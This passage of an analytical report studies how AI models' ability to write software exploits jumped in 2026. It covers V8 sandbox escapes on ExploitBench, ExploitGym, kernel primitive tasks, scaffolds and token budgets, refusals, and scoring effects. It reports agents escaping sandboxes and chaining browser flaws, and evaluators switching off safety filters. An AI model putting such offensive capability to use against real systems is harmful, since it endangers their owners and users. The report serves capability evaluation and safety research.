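The type of flaw also mattered less once a model could escape the sandbox. The weaker models did best on flaws in how V8 handles a code format called WebAssembly. Of Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits, six used flaws of this type, three used flaws in or near the JavaScript compiler, and nine used flaws from an older, mixed set. A complete exploit of any flaw in the test must escape the sandbox, so a model that learns to do this improves on many flaws at once, as the bottleneck account requires.

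### Whether the models ran out of turns

Lee and Brumley found few signs that the older models stopped at the sandbox, which comes late in the work, because they had run out of turns. If they had, failed runs should have clustered near the 300-turn limit, but these runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left.

The timings suggest that the older models had time to get out of the sandbox if they had known how. Opus 4.7 first gained control inside the sandbox at turn 161 on average and GPT-5.5 at turn 155, which left each about 140 turns. Mythos Preview gained control at turn 139 on average and got out at turn 206, a gap of roughly 70 turns, although the averages cover different runs. When Lee and Brumley coached GPT-5.5 to keep going, it gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13 but got out on one instead of two.

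The 300-turn limit may have prevented Mythos Preview from succeeding more often. Its escape times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 67 turns, so some of its slower runs were probably still making progress when they reached the limit. In Lee and Brumley's figures for the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it had its first primitives by about turn 40 and wider control inside the sandbox by turn 60, and it finished between turns 110 and 200. These figures don't show each step taking about ten times as many turns as the last, as Lee and Brumley claim when they argue that more turns alone would help little.

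Unused turns also don't rule out accumulated errors as the cause of failure. An unreliable agent might make a mistake at turn 100, wrongly conclude that the flaw is useless, and stop with 200 turns left. Stopping early is therefore strong evidence against a shortage of turns but only weak evidence against an accumulation of errors.

### Partial progress in other tests

Anthropic's Firefox test ran without a browser sandbox, so the V8 sandbox can't have stopped Opus 4.6 there. The test also recorded partial control, so its results can be split into the same two steps. Opus 4.6 got at least partial control in 38 of its 250 attempts and turned 2 of those (5 per cent) into full exploits. Mythos Preview got at least partial control in 210 attempts and turned 181 of those (86 per cent) into full exploits.

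Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at the last step, finishing the exploit, but it was also better at the earlier step of getting partial control. Opus 4.6 would have scored about 13 per cent if it had matched Mythos Preview only at finishing, and about 4 per cent if it had matched it only at getting partial control. With both improvements, Mythos Preview scored 72 per cent.

Anthropic's internal crash test covers many more programs, with roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades crashes on five tiers, with tier 5 the most serious. Carlini and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

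Mythos Preview therefore caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as either older model, if the counts for tiers 1 and 2 don't overlap. At the same ratio of serious to minor crashes, it would have had about two crashes at tier 3 or above, but it had more than ten. The test records the worst crash for each target, and more of these serious crashes ended at tier 5 than at tier 3 or 4 if the "handful" was fewer than ten. Attempts that got past tier 2 seem often to have reached tier 5, as one would expect if the hardest step came between tiers 2 and 3. However, the numbers of serious crashes are very small, with only one from each older model.

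Results differ for operating-system kernels. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench, which has 45 tasks built from 40 publicly known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires one specific primitive, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in the kernel's memory, and a program inspects the kernel to check the result. The agent doesn't have to combine primitives into a full attack. It can make up to 200 tool calls on Linux and 300 on Windows.

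Jang and colleagues published the test in September, but the models they tested either predated the April jump or were smaller. These were Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, and the open-weight models Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B. The table gives results on the 25 Linux tasks for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, each run in its own developer's coding tool. For the last column, the agent also received a proof of concept for the flaw.

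| Model | Caused a kernel fault | Built the primitive | Built it when given a proof of concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The four strongest models caused a fault fairly often, and their main difficulty was turning it into something useful. Opus 4.6 reached the flaw in 7 of its 11 failures, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of its 20. But the number of tasks on which models built the primitive ranged from 3 to 14, with no sign of a single barrier that stopped every older model. The same models did much worse on the 20 Windows tasks. Without a proof of concept, none solved more than one, and Opus 4.6 caused a crash in only five. The Windows tasks had different tools, no source code and a different target primitive, so it is hard to say which of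 these made them so difficult.

The last column is close to an experiment on bottlenecks, because giving a model a proof of concept removes most of the work of triggering the flaw. Opus 4.6 solved nine more tasks with this help and Sonnet 4.6 solved twelve more, while Haiku 4.5 still solved none. Removing one obstacle helps a model that can already handle the others, which Haiku 4.5 evidently could not.

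Turn limits again explain only some of the failures. Among failed runs with a proof of concept, 9 per cent on Linux and 16 per cent on Windows used at least nine-tenths of their allowed turns. Jang and colleagues reran five failed Windows tasks with a limit of 600 calls and revised instructions, and one succeeded, at call 317. They warn that a higher limit might help some runs.

Opus 4.6 could build a working primitive on more than half of these Linux tasks, but in ExploitGym it completed an exploit for only one of 193 Linux kernel flaws. Although the two tests differ in many ways, including which flaws they use, the gap suggests that by February the model could produce many of the parts of a kernel exploit but seldom put them together. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that worked with Mythos Preview, named the ability to chain small primitives into a working exploit as one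 of two features that set Mythos Preview apart.

### The same test after April

Soon after Mythos Preview, OpenAI released details of a model that got further than its previous best, which had been stuck inside V8's sandbox. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the new model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on Chromium and Firefox, where it found bugs and built primitives but did not produce a complete working chain on its own.

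In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for this work, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 did not use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with an average of 20.

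The percentages measure partial progress. According to Epoch AI, the score on ExploitBench's public leaderboard is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model demonstrates. Nine of the 16 don't require escaping the sandbox, so a model that did everything except escape would score 56 per cent, and one that triggered every flaw but did nothing more would score 31 per cent. Kimi K3 and its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, would both have scored zero on a pass/fail test. But if AISI and CAISI scored their runs the way the leaderboard does, K3 must have gained control inside the sandbox at least sometimes, which K2.6 never did in Lee and Brumley's main comparison.

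Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. It could therefore occasionally stay on course through a long task, so its failure on ExploitBench probably reflects something more specific to exploits. The comparison is loose because the simulated network is weakly defended.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September the model scored 100 per cent on the original test, compared with 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 for Anthropic's Opus 5. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws because it worried the models might have learned about the old ones in training. On this version, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code in 39 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5 per cent.

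OpenAI blamed the 300-turn limit for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and reported that the model reached 11.5 per cent in a test where it hit fewer limits. A shortage of turns can therefore lower a score considerably, though it does little to explain where the models of April and May got stuck. Something else must account for the remaining gap between 11.5 and 39 per cent.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra also got past the stage that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Twice within six months, a new model completed a kind of exploit that leading models had only partly completed a few months earlier.

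### One blocked stage or gains at every stage

The zeros on ExploitBench had a common cause, which is consistent with the bottleneck account. Four of the older models regularly gained control inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it, and no earlier stage separated success from failure as clearly.

Mythos Preview was also better than Opus 4.7 at the earlier work of gaining control inside the sandbox, which it managed on 35 flaws and Opus 4.7 on 12. If Opus 4.7 had matched Mythos Preview only from that point on, it would have completed about 6 exploits, compared with Mythos Preview's 18. This estimate may be a little low, since the flaws that a weaker model can control are probably the easier ones to finish, but Opus 4.7 could not have completed more than 12.

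The improvement in escaping the sandbox wasn't clearly larger than the improvement in gaining control inside it. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox in about a quarter of its runs and Mythos Preview in four-fifths, which multiplies the odds by about 12. The odds of getting out rose about tenfold. Because GPT-5.5 got out only twice, the true gain at that stage could be anything from threefold to ninetyfold, so an unusually large improvement there is possible, but it isn't needed to explain the figures. Roughly equal gains at each stage would have produced the same result, and the change would have seemed to happen at the stage where older models' success rate was closest to zero.

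A stage can also contain many steps. After Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox, it took dozens of turns to get out, and ExploitBench doesn't score progress between those two points. If getting out consists of twenty small steps, small gains in reliability on each would look like a sudden success at a single hard step. Finer grading could show whether this happened, as could results from successive checkpoints of one model.

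Pass/fail scores hid earlier progress, mostly in the stages leading up to the sandbox. The older models had made little progress on the hardest stage itself. They were weak at turning partial control into full control in V8, Firefox and probably the Linux kernel. No single obstacle was common to all three, so a broad weakness in the later part of the work is more likely than one missing technique.

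The two accounts imply different results for the next model to approach this barrier. Suppose a developer's current model performs like GPT-5.5, which gains control inside the sandbox in 25 per cent of runs and gets out in under 2 per cent of all runs. If one missing skill is holding the model back, its successor could still gain control in about 25 per cent of runs but escape in 41 per cent of those, the same rate as Mythos Preview. If skills improve together, a successor halfway to Mythos Preview, measured in odds, would gain control in about 54 per cent of runs and escape in about 18 per cent of those.

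Both successors would get out of the sandbox in about 10 per cent of all runs, so testers could not tell them apart by counting finished exploits. If skills improve together, testers could watch success rates at the earlier stages and expect complete exploits to follow as those rates rise. But if one stage is a true bottleneck, the earlier rates could stay flat for several releases, and testers could not use them to predict when a model will get through.

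## What larger budgets and better scaffolds contribute

Testers choose the software around a model (its scaffold) and how long it can work (its budget), and both affect how many exploits it finishes. If Mythos Preview had a better scaffold or a larger budget than earlier models, part of the April jump would come from the test set-up rather than the model.

It is easy to confuse the scaffold and the budget, which testers control, with how much a model gains from a larger budget, which they don't. One model may still be making progress after 50 million tokens, while another gets stuck after one million and makes no further progress with the rest. A new scaffold or a higher limit won't help an old model much if the model can't use the extra tokens.

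### One model, several scaffolds

Lee and Brumley tested the effect of the scaffold by running ExploitBench in three ways. Their plain runner gives every model the same instructions and six tools. It provides no advice during the run and does not manage a long history.

In a coached version, the runner prompts the model to submit what it has after fifty turns without a submission, and to continue if it stops early. When three-quarters of the turns are gone, the runner sends the model a message with the number remaining and a suggestion to consolidate. For GPT-5.5 only, Lee and Brumley also replaced their runner with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which has its own prompts and its own way of managing history.

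The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, that each model took to each stage in the best of three runs.

| Model and set-up | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
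| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Opus 4.7, plain | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Opus 4.7, coached | 12 | 1 | 0 | $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

At the middle stage, GPT-5.5 went from 13 flaws with the plain runner to 22 with coaching and 20 with Codex. Because two such different changes brought similar gains, the plain runner probably understated what the model could do there. GPT-5.5 had trailed Mythos Preview by 22 flaws with the plain runner, and coaching made up nine of them.

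Neither change helped GPT-5.5 escape the sandbox more often. It completed its only exploit with Codex, on a flaw where, with the plain runner, it had already demonstrated everything except running its own code. Mythos Preview exploited the same flaw in all three of its plain runs. The best scaffold therefore added one complete exploit to GPT-5.5's total, while Mythos Preview led by 18 complete exploits on the plain runner.

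Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have done worse with coaching, but the cause may be failed calls to Google's service rather than the prompts. Lee and Brumley report that these failures, which ended runs early, became about three times as common in the coached runs. With coaching, the model also reached the patched code on only 29 flaws instead of 40. That stage mostly requires reading the patch, so runs ending early would explain the drop better than bad advice would.

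The fall in Mythos Preview's complete exploits, from 18 in the plain runs to 16 in the coached ones, is probably noise. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model exploited 21 different flaws across the two sets of runs, so it must have exploited 13 in both, five only in the plain runs and three only in the coached ones. A difference of two in the totals means little when the two sets differ this much on individual flaws.

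A run by Mythos Preview cost about twenty times as much as a run by GPT-5.5 with Codex, so the money for three Mythos Preview runs at each flaw would have paid for about sixty with Codex. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of its 123 Codex runs. If it had that same chance on every flaw, sixty runs at each would produce about 16 complete exploits, nearly as many as Mythos Preview produced, but the chance almost certainly varies between flaws, since GPT-5.5 came closest on the same one with both set-ups. Lee and Brumley gave the models equal turns, and nobody has published the comparison at equal cost.

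Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic's own tests used the same "simple agentic scaffold" as their earlier flaw-finding work. It consists of an isolated container, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. Each agent starts from a different file, and a final agent checks whether the reported bugs are real and interesting. They describe this setup for finding flaws, but they also mention researchers who built scaffolds to turn flaws into exploits without human help, so some of the exploits Anthropic described in April may have had more support.

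ExploitGym allows a cleaner comparison because it lists the same Claude Code version, maximum reasoning setting and two-hour limit for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 157. The only listed difference in setup is a file of extra instructions for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's coached runs show that instructions can matter, but no scaffold change in ExploitBench came close to a tenfold gain at any stage where a model was already succeeding regularly.

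Results from ordinary programming also suggest that scaffolds have a moderate effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code. On the related test SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. These differences are larger than many of the gains developers announce for new models.

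A survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports a still wider range for the older GPT-4o, from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent. It finds that complicated scaffolds do not reliably beat simple ones. Newer models made more difference than scaffolds. With one scaffold, the score rose from 49.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2 per cent with Opus 4.

The GPT-4o range amounts to roughly doubling the odds of success. The same improvement would have raised Opus 4.6's Firefox score from 0.8 per cent to a little under 2 per cent. This estimate is rough, because the GPT-4o range comes from repairing software rather than writing exploits, but it is far below the 72.4 per cent that Mythos Preview scored.

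### What more tokens buy

AISI and Irregular jointly studied budgets, each using part of its private collection of security tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. They tested models released before and during November 2025.

All the models did better with larger budgets, and the November models gained more than the older ones. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

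AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a little more than five points for each doubling of the budget. At the same rate, reaching 60 per cent would take more than 2 billion tokens. A larger budget can raise a low score considerably, but further gains soon require far more tokens.

AISI could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the scaffold and how much from the models. A model can't use 50 million tokens unless the scaffold manages its history. But the older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, and the newer ones gained more. This suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model.

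AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* separates the effects of model and budget more clearly. It compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The Last Ones is the corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, and Cooling Tower is an industrial control system, where it takes seven.

With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose almost sixfold in 18 months, from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no levelling-off. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated at the time that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for all 32, so the last ten contain more than half the work.

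A larger token budget widens the gap between old models and new ones, because more tokens hardly help a model that has already got stuck. GPT-4o levelled off well before 10 million tokens, according to Epoch AI, so a limit of 100 million would probably have left it near 1.7 steps. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to an average of 16 when AISI raised its budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million. It completed about six times as many steps as GPT-4o at the smaller budget, and would probably have completed more than nine times as many at the larger one.

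Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens in AISI's first test of it, six more than Opus 4.6. That is about as much as Opus 4.6 gained from a tenfold increase in budget. If the logarithmic trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview's average. On this network, then, the new model was worth roughly a tenfold increase in spending on tokens, before any difference in price. (AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further with more than 100 million tokens too.)

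These gains can be limited. On Cooling Tower, the Industrial range, the most recent of the seven models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third step.

Comparing two runs with different budgets exaggerates the budget's effect if the second run also gives the model another chance. This probably happened when Lyptus retested only the tasks a model had failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) avoided this problem by applying lower limits to runs already recorded, counting a challenge as solved only if the model had solved it before spending that much. On Cybench, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent of challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 per cent with $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent within $2.10, but gained little from the last part of that budget because it had already solved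 most of the challenges it could.

Such limits vary widely between studies, even for the same kind of puzzle. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) stops any attempt that reaches $3 and counts it as a failure. AISI's average run cost about $10 with the 50-million-token limit. A difference between the two studies' scores could easily come from their different budgets.

Outside benchmarks, budgets can change at the same time as models. Epoch AI found that after Mythos Preview appeared, 21 organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for running Anthropic's models. Epoch AI concluded that the increase could reflect extra spending as well as a better model, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

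### When more time stops helping

Wang and colleagues reran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym with six hours per flaw instead of two, and only Mythos Preview benefited much from the extra time. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within the first half-hour and made virtually no progress after that. Mythos Preview's total climbed steeply for the first hour and was still rising well after the second, with no clear plateau.

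In the two-hour tests, the models together exploited 190 different flaws, going by the published totals and overlaps. Wang and colleagues report 239 when the six-hour runs are included. Mythos Preview must have exploited nearly all of the additional 49, because Opus 4.6 had levelled off so early. Some may have come from having another attempt rather than from the extra hours.

In the two-hour tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 286 calls to the model per flaw and Mythos Preview averaged 289, so Opus 4.6 had not simply stopped working. The two may still have used different numbers of tokens, and Mythos Preview took longer, averaging 102 minutes against 67. But longer runs don't easily explain a tenfold difference in exploits when both models made about the same number of calls.

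Successful runs took Opus 4.6 an average of 102 calls and 18 minutes, compared with 226 calls and 55 minutes for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 quickly exploited a few easy flaws, then kept working on the others without success. Mythos Preview could still finish an exploit after hundreds of calls.

A simple formula separates the two ways to fail. Suppose a model can solve a share *c* of the tasks if it has unlimited tokens, and *F*(*B*) is the fraction of those that it finishes within a budget *B*. Its score is

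*S*(*B*) = *c* × *F*(*B*).

A larger budget can bring *F* closer to 1, but it does not change *c*. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 had apparently reached its ceiling after half an hour, with *c* at about 1.7 per cent. Mythos Preview had not reached its ceiling after six hours, so its *c* is unknown.

The same Opus 4.6 did benefit from more tokens on The Last Ones, so how much a larger budget helps depends on the task as well as the model. A likely reason is that a weakly defended network offers many things to try, and an agent that fails on one machine can move to another. But an exploit for a given flaw may have only a few workable routes, and if the model can't complete a necessary stage, more attempts at it won't help much. AISI notes that METR's results also suggest the gains from larger budgets may not continue on some software tasks.

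An attacker could spend the money on fresh attempts instead of longer ones. At 0.8 per cent per attempt, Opus 4.6 would need about 160 independent attempts at the Firefox test to have the same chance of at least one success as Mythos Preview had in a single attempt. That is affordable, since Anthropic's original experiment spent about $4,000 and produced two exploits. Retrying can therefore make up for low reliability on a flaw that a model sometimes exploits, but not on one it can't exploit at all.

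### How a fixed limit can make steady progress look sudden

Suppose each new model typically needs half as many tokens as the one before to write a certain exploit. About two-thirds of a model's runs need between half and twice its typical number. A tester stops every run at 40 million tokens.

| Tokens the model typically needs | Success with a limit of 40 million | Success with a limit of 160 million |
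|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2% | 50% |
| 80 million | 16% | 84% |
| 40 million | 50% | 98% |
| 20 million | 84% | over 99% |
| 10 million | 98% | over 99% |

Progress is perfectly steady here, yet with the lower limit the score rises from 2 per cent for the first model to 84 per cent for the fourth. Someone who saw only those two results would report a jump. With the higher limit, the same models would have passed 50 per cent two releases earlier. When the jump appears therefore depends on the limit the tester chooses, even though that choice has no effect on the models.

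On these assumptions, the Firefox score would rise from 0.8 to 72.4 per cent if the number of tokens needed halved three times. Mythos Preview would then need an eighth as many tokens as Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 could have matched its score with eight times the budget. If the number of tokens varied less between runs, a smaller gain in efficiency would be enough.

The ExploitGym curves are evidence against larger budgets as the main explanation. Raising Opus 4.6's time limit from half an hour to six hours hardly increased the number of exploits it produced. The model may not have used all that time, and results across hundreds of different flaws may not show what repeated attempts at one exploit would achieve. But if the model had merely been slow, it should have produced many of its exploits in the later hours, as Mythos Preview did.

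Fixed limits do explain some of the abruptness elsewhere. For example, looser limits doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the newer V8 flaws in OpenAI's tests. The AISI tasks that took between 10 and 50 million tokens to solve would also look suddenly solvable to anyone who raised the limit and changed the model at the same time.

The comparisons behind the April jump mostly avoided that mistake, because AISI's time-horizon estimates and ExploitBench each held every model to the same limit. A low limit may even have made the gap between models look smaller than it was.

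### Refusing and giving up

A model can also score badly because it declines to do the task or decides too soon that it can't be done. The clearest case is Opus 4.7, which scored below the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym partly because it stopped early. It averaged 54 calls per flaw, less than a fifth as many as Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues had set its reasoning effort below the maximum because they often saw it end runs early.

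Stopping is sometimes the right decision, since roughly a third of ExploitGym's flaws probably can't be exploited. An agent that recognises such a flaw quickly saves money without losing any points. To account for these savings, Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The table shows this measure, calculated from Wang and colleagues' cost estimates, which don't cover Mythos Preview.

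| Model | Exploits | Average cost per attempt | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | about $1,300 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | about $440 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | about $420 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | about $260 |

Opus 4.7 built half as many exploits as Opus 4.6, but each one cost only a third as much. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is smaller when measured by cost per exploit (1.6 times) than by number of exploits (2.2 times).

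Persistence alone would not have raised Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview's level. In ExploitBench's coached runs, where the runner prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, its average cost rose by about half. It still gained control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws, the same number as without coaching, and escaped the sandbox on one. Giving up early probably explains much of why it scored below Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, but much less of the gap between the Opus models and Mythos Preview.

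Refusals on safety grounds had little effect on ExploitGym's main results. With the developers' filters off, GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23. If GPT-5.4 had attempted all 36 and succeeded at its usual rate, it would have exploited only about two more flaws.

The filters make far more difference than any scaffold or budget. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on and used the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 120 exploits to none. The filters blocked 88.2 per cent of runs before the agent had used a tool, and the rest never got beyond initial exploration.

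Tests on publicly available models can therefore give badly misleading scores. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, which counted refusals as failures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero because it refused all 117 attempts. The same model earned 88.4 per cent of the points in a defensive exercise on investigating security logs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4 per cent on Cybench because it refused 106 attempts and solved the challenge in the other 11. On a chart of scores by release date, OpenAI's models would seem to fall from 94 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and turning the safeguards off would look like a sudden gain in skill.

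## How scoring and test design can create or hide a jump

Two testers who give a model the same scaffold, budget and safeguards can still report very different progress if they score the results differently. AI researchers were arguing about this for simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and exam questions, several years before any model could write a browser exploit. Much of that debate also applies to exploit development.

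### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it. In three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at 68 billion. Extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

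Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the abrupt rises they reported might come from how the tests were scored. If a tester gives credit only for a completely correct answer, small improvements can build up for a long time before the score moves. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since abrupt rises also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between given answers. But when they measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answers on six of the tasks, they found improvement even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance.

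In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this worry into a full argument. It has four premises:

1. A model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly with size. For a model with *N* parameters, they suppose that the chance of getting one token right is *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*), where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. This rises steadily towards 1.
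2. The tester gives credit only if all *L* tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, the score is about *p*^*L*.
3. The test has too few questions to register the very low scores of small models, which therefore appear as zeros.
4. Researchers have tested few large models, so the chart has gaps where the rise takes place.

A chart drawn under these conditions shows a sudden rise from near zero, although no model changed suddenly. For example, if accuracy on a single digit goes from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the share of fully correct five-digit answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors aren't independent, but their argument works if the second premise holds roughly.

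They tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs gave a smooth curve. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two measures. One requires the answer to match the expected text exactly, and the other gives full marks or none on a multiple-choice question.

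Selecting from many results may also produce some leaps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and ten families of models, which gives nearly 90,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues say about a million), and a few would probably show a leap by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the claimed leaps were products of the analysis, but not that real leaps are impossible.

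An exploit isn't a string of digits with one correct value, but the argument has a more general form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) supposes that a model of size *s* has a continuous underlying score *Z*ₛ and that the test reports only how often this score passes a threshold *τ*:

*A*ₛ = P(*Z*ₛ > *τ*).

For exploit development, *Z*ₛ would be how much progress the agent makes toward an exploit, and the threshold *τ* would be a working exploit. The reported success rate can rise sharply even while the agent's typical progress grows slowly.

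### Abilities that stay abrupt under smooth measures

Later researchers disputed how much of the evidence this argument explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which scores still leap when measured differently, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for leaps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total rise in score by the typical step from one model to the next. Four successive models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, even though the score leaps by 70 percentage points at the last step.

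Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data. They compared the models by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. The threshold remained when they rescored the exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

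They also found a problem with the Brier score, one of the smooth measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model can score 0.75 with no knowledge of the answer by giving each option an equal probability. Before the models in the experiment reached the threshold, their scores improved towards 0.75, which means they had become less confident in their guesses but no better at answering the questions. A smoothly improving score can therefore reflect something other than progress on the task.

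Du and colleagues, though, found a delayed start rather than a leap, since scores climbed gradually once models passed the threshold. If exploit development followed this pattern, a tester would see a long run of zeros and then steady improvement over several models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) did find something close to an on-off switch. The researchers trained hundreds of small models of various sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and one for models that hadn't. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As model size increased, the share of successful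 training runs rose gradually, but the typical result jumped.

The same happened with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on text that included exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required form, and the rest scored at chance level or better. At 5 per cent, nearly all the copies scored near zero, and above 20 per cent none did.

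This matters for the April jump because a developer rarely trains a large model many times. If the chance that a training run produces a model that can write exploits rises slowly from year to year, the public will still see a sharp change when a run succeeds. The change in the model would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how fast the developer's methods were improving, and repeating the same training might not produce it.

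*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly at the same time during a single training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported leaps but not all. It does not settle which of the remaining leaps reflect a real change in how a model works internally.

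None of these experiments involved exploits, and most used models thousands of times smaller than today's. But they show that ability can change sharply, so a tester can't dismiss a jump just because the scoring was all-or-nothing. The tester has to rescore the results to see whether the jump remains.

### Half marks for half an exploit

Anthropic's Firefox test recorded partial control of the program as well as full exploits, so its results are easy to rescore. The table shows the two models' scores with different amounts of partial credit.

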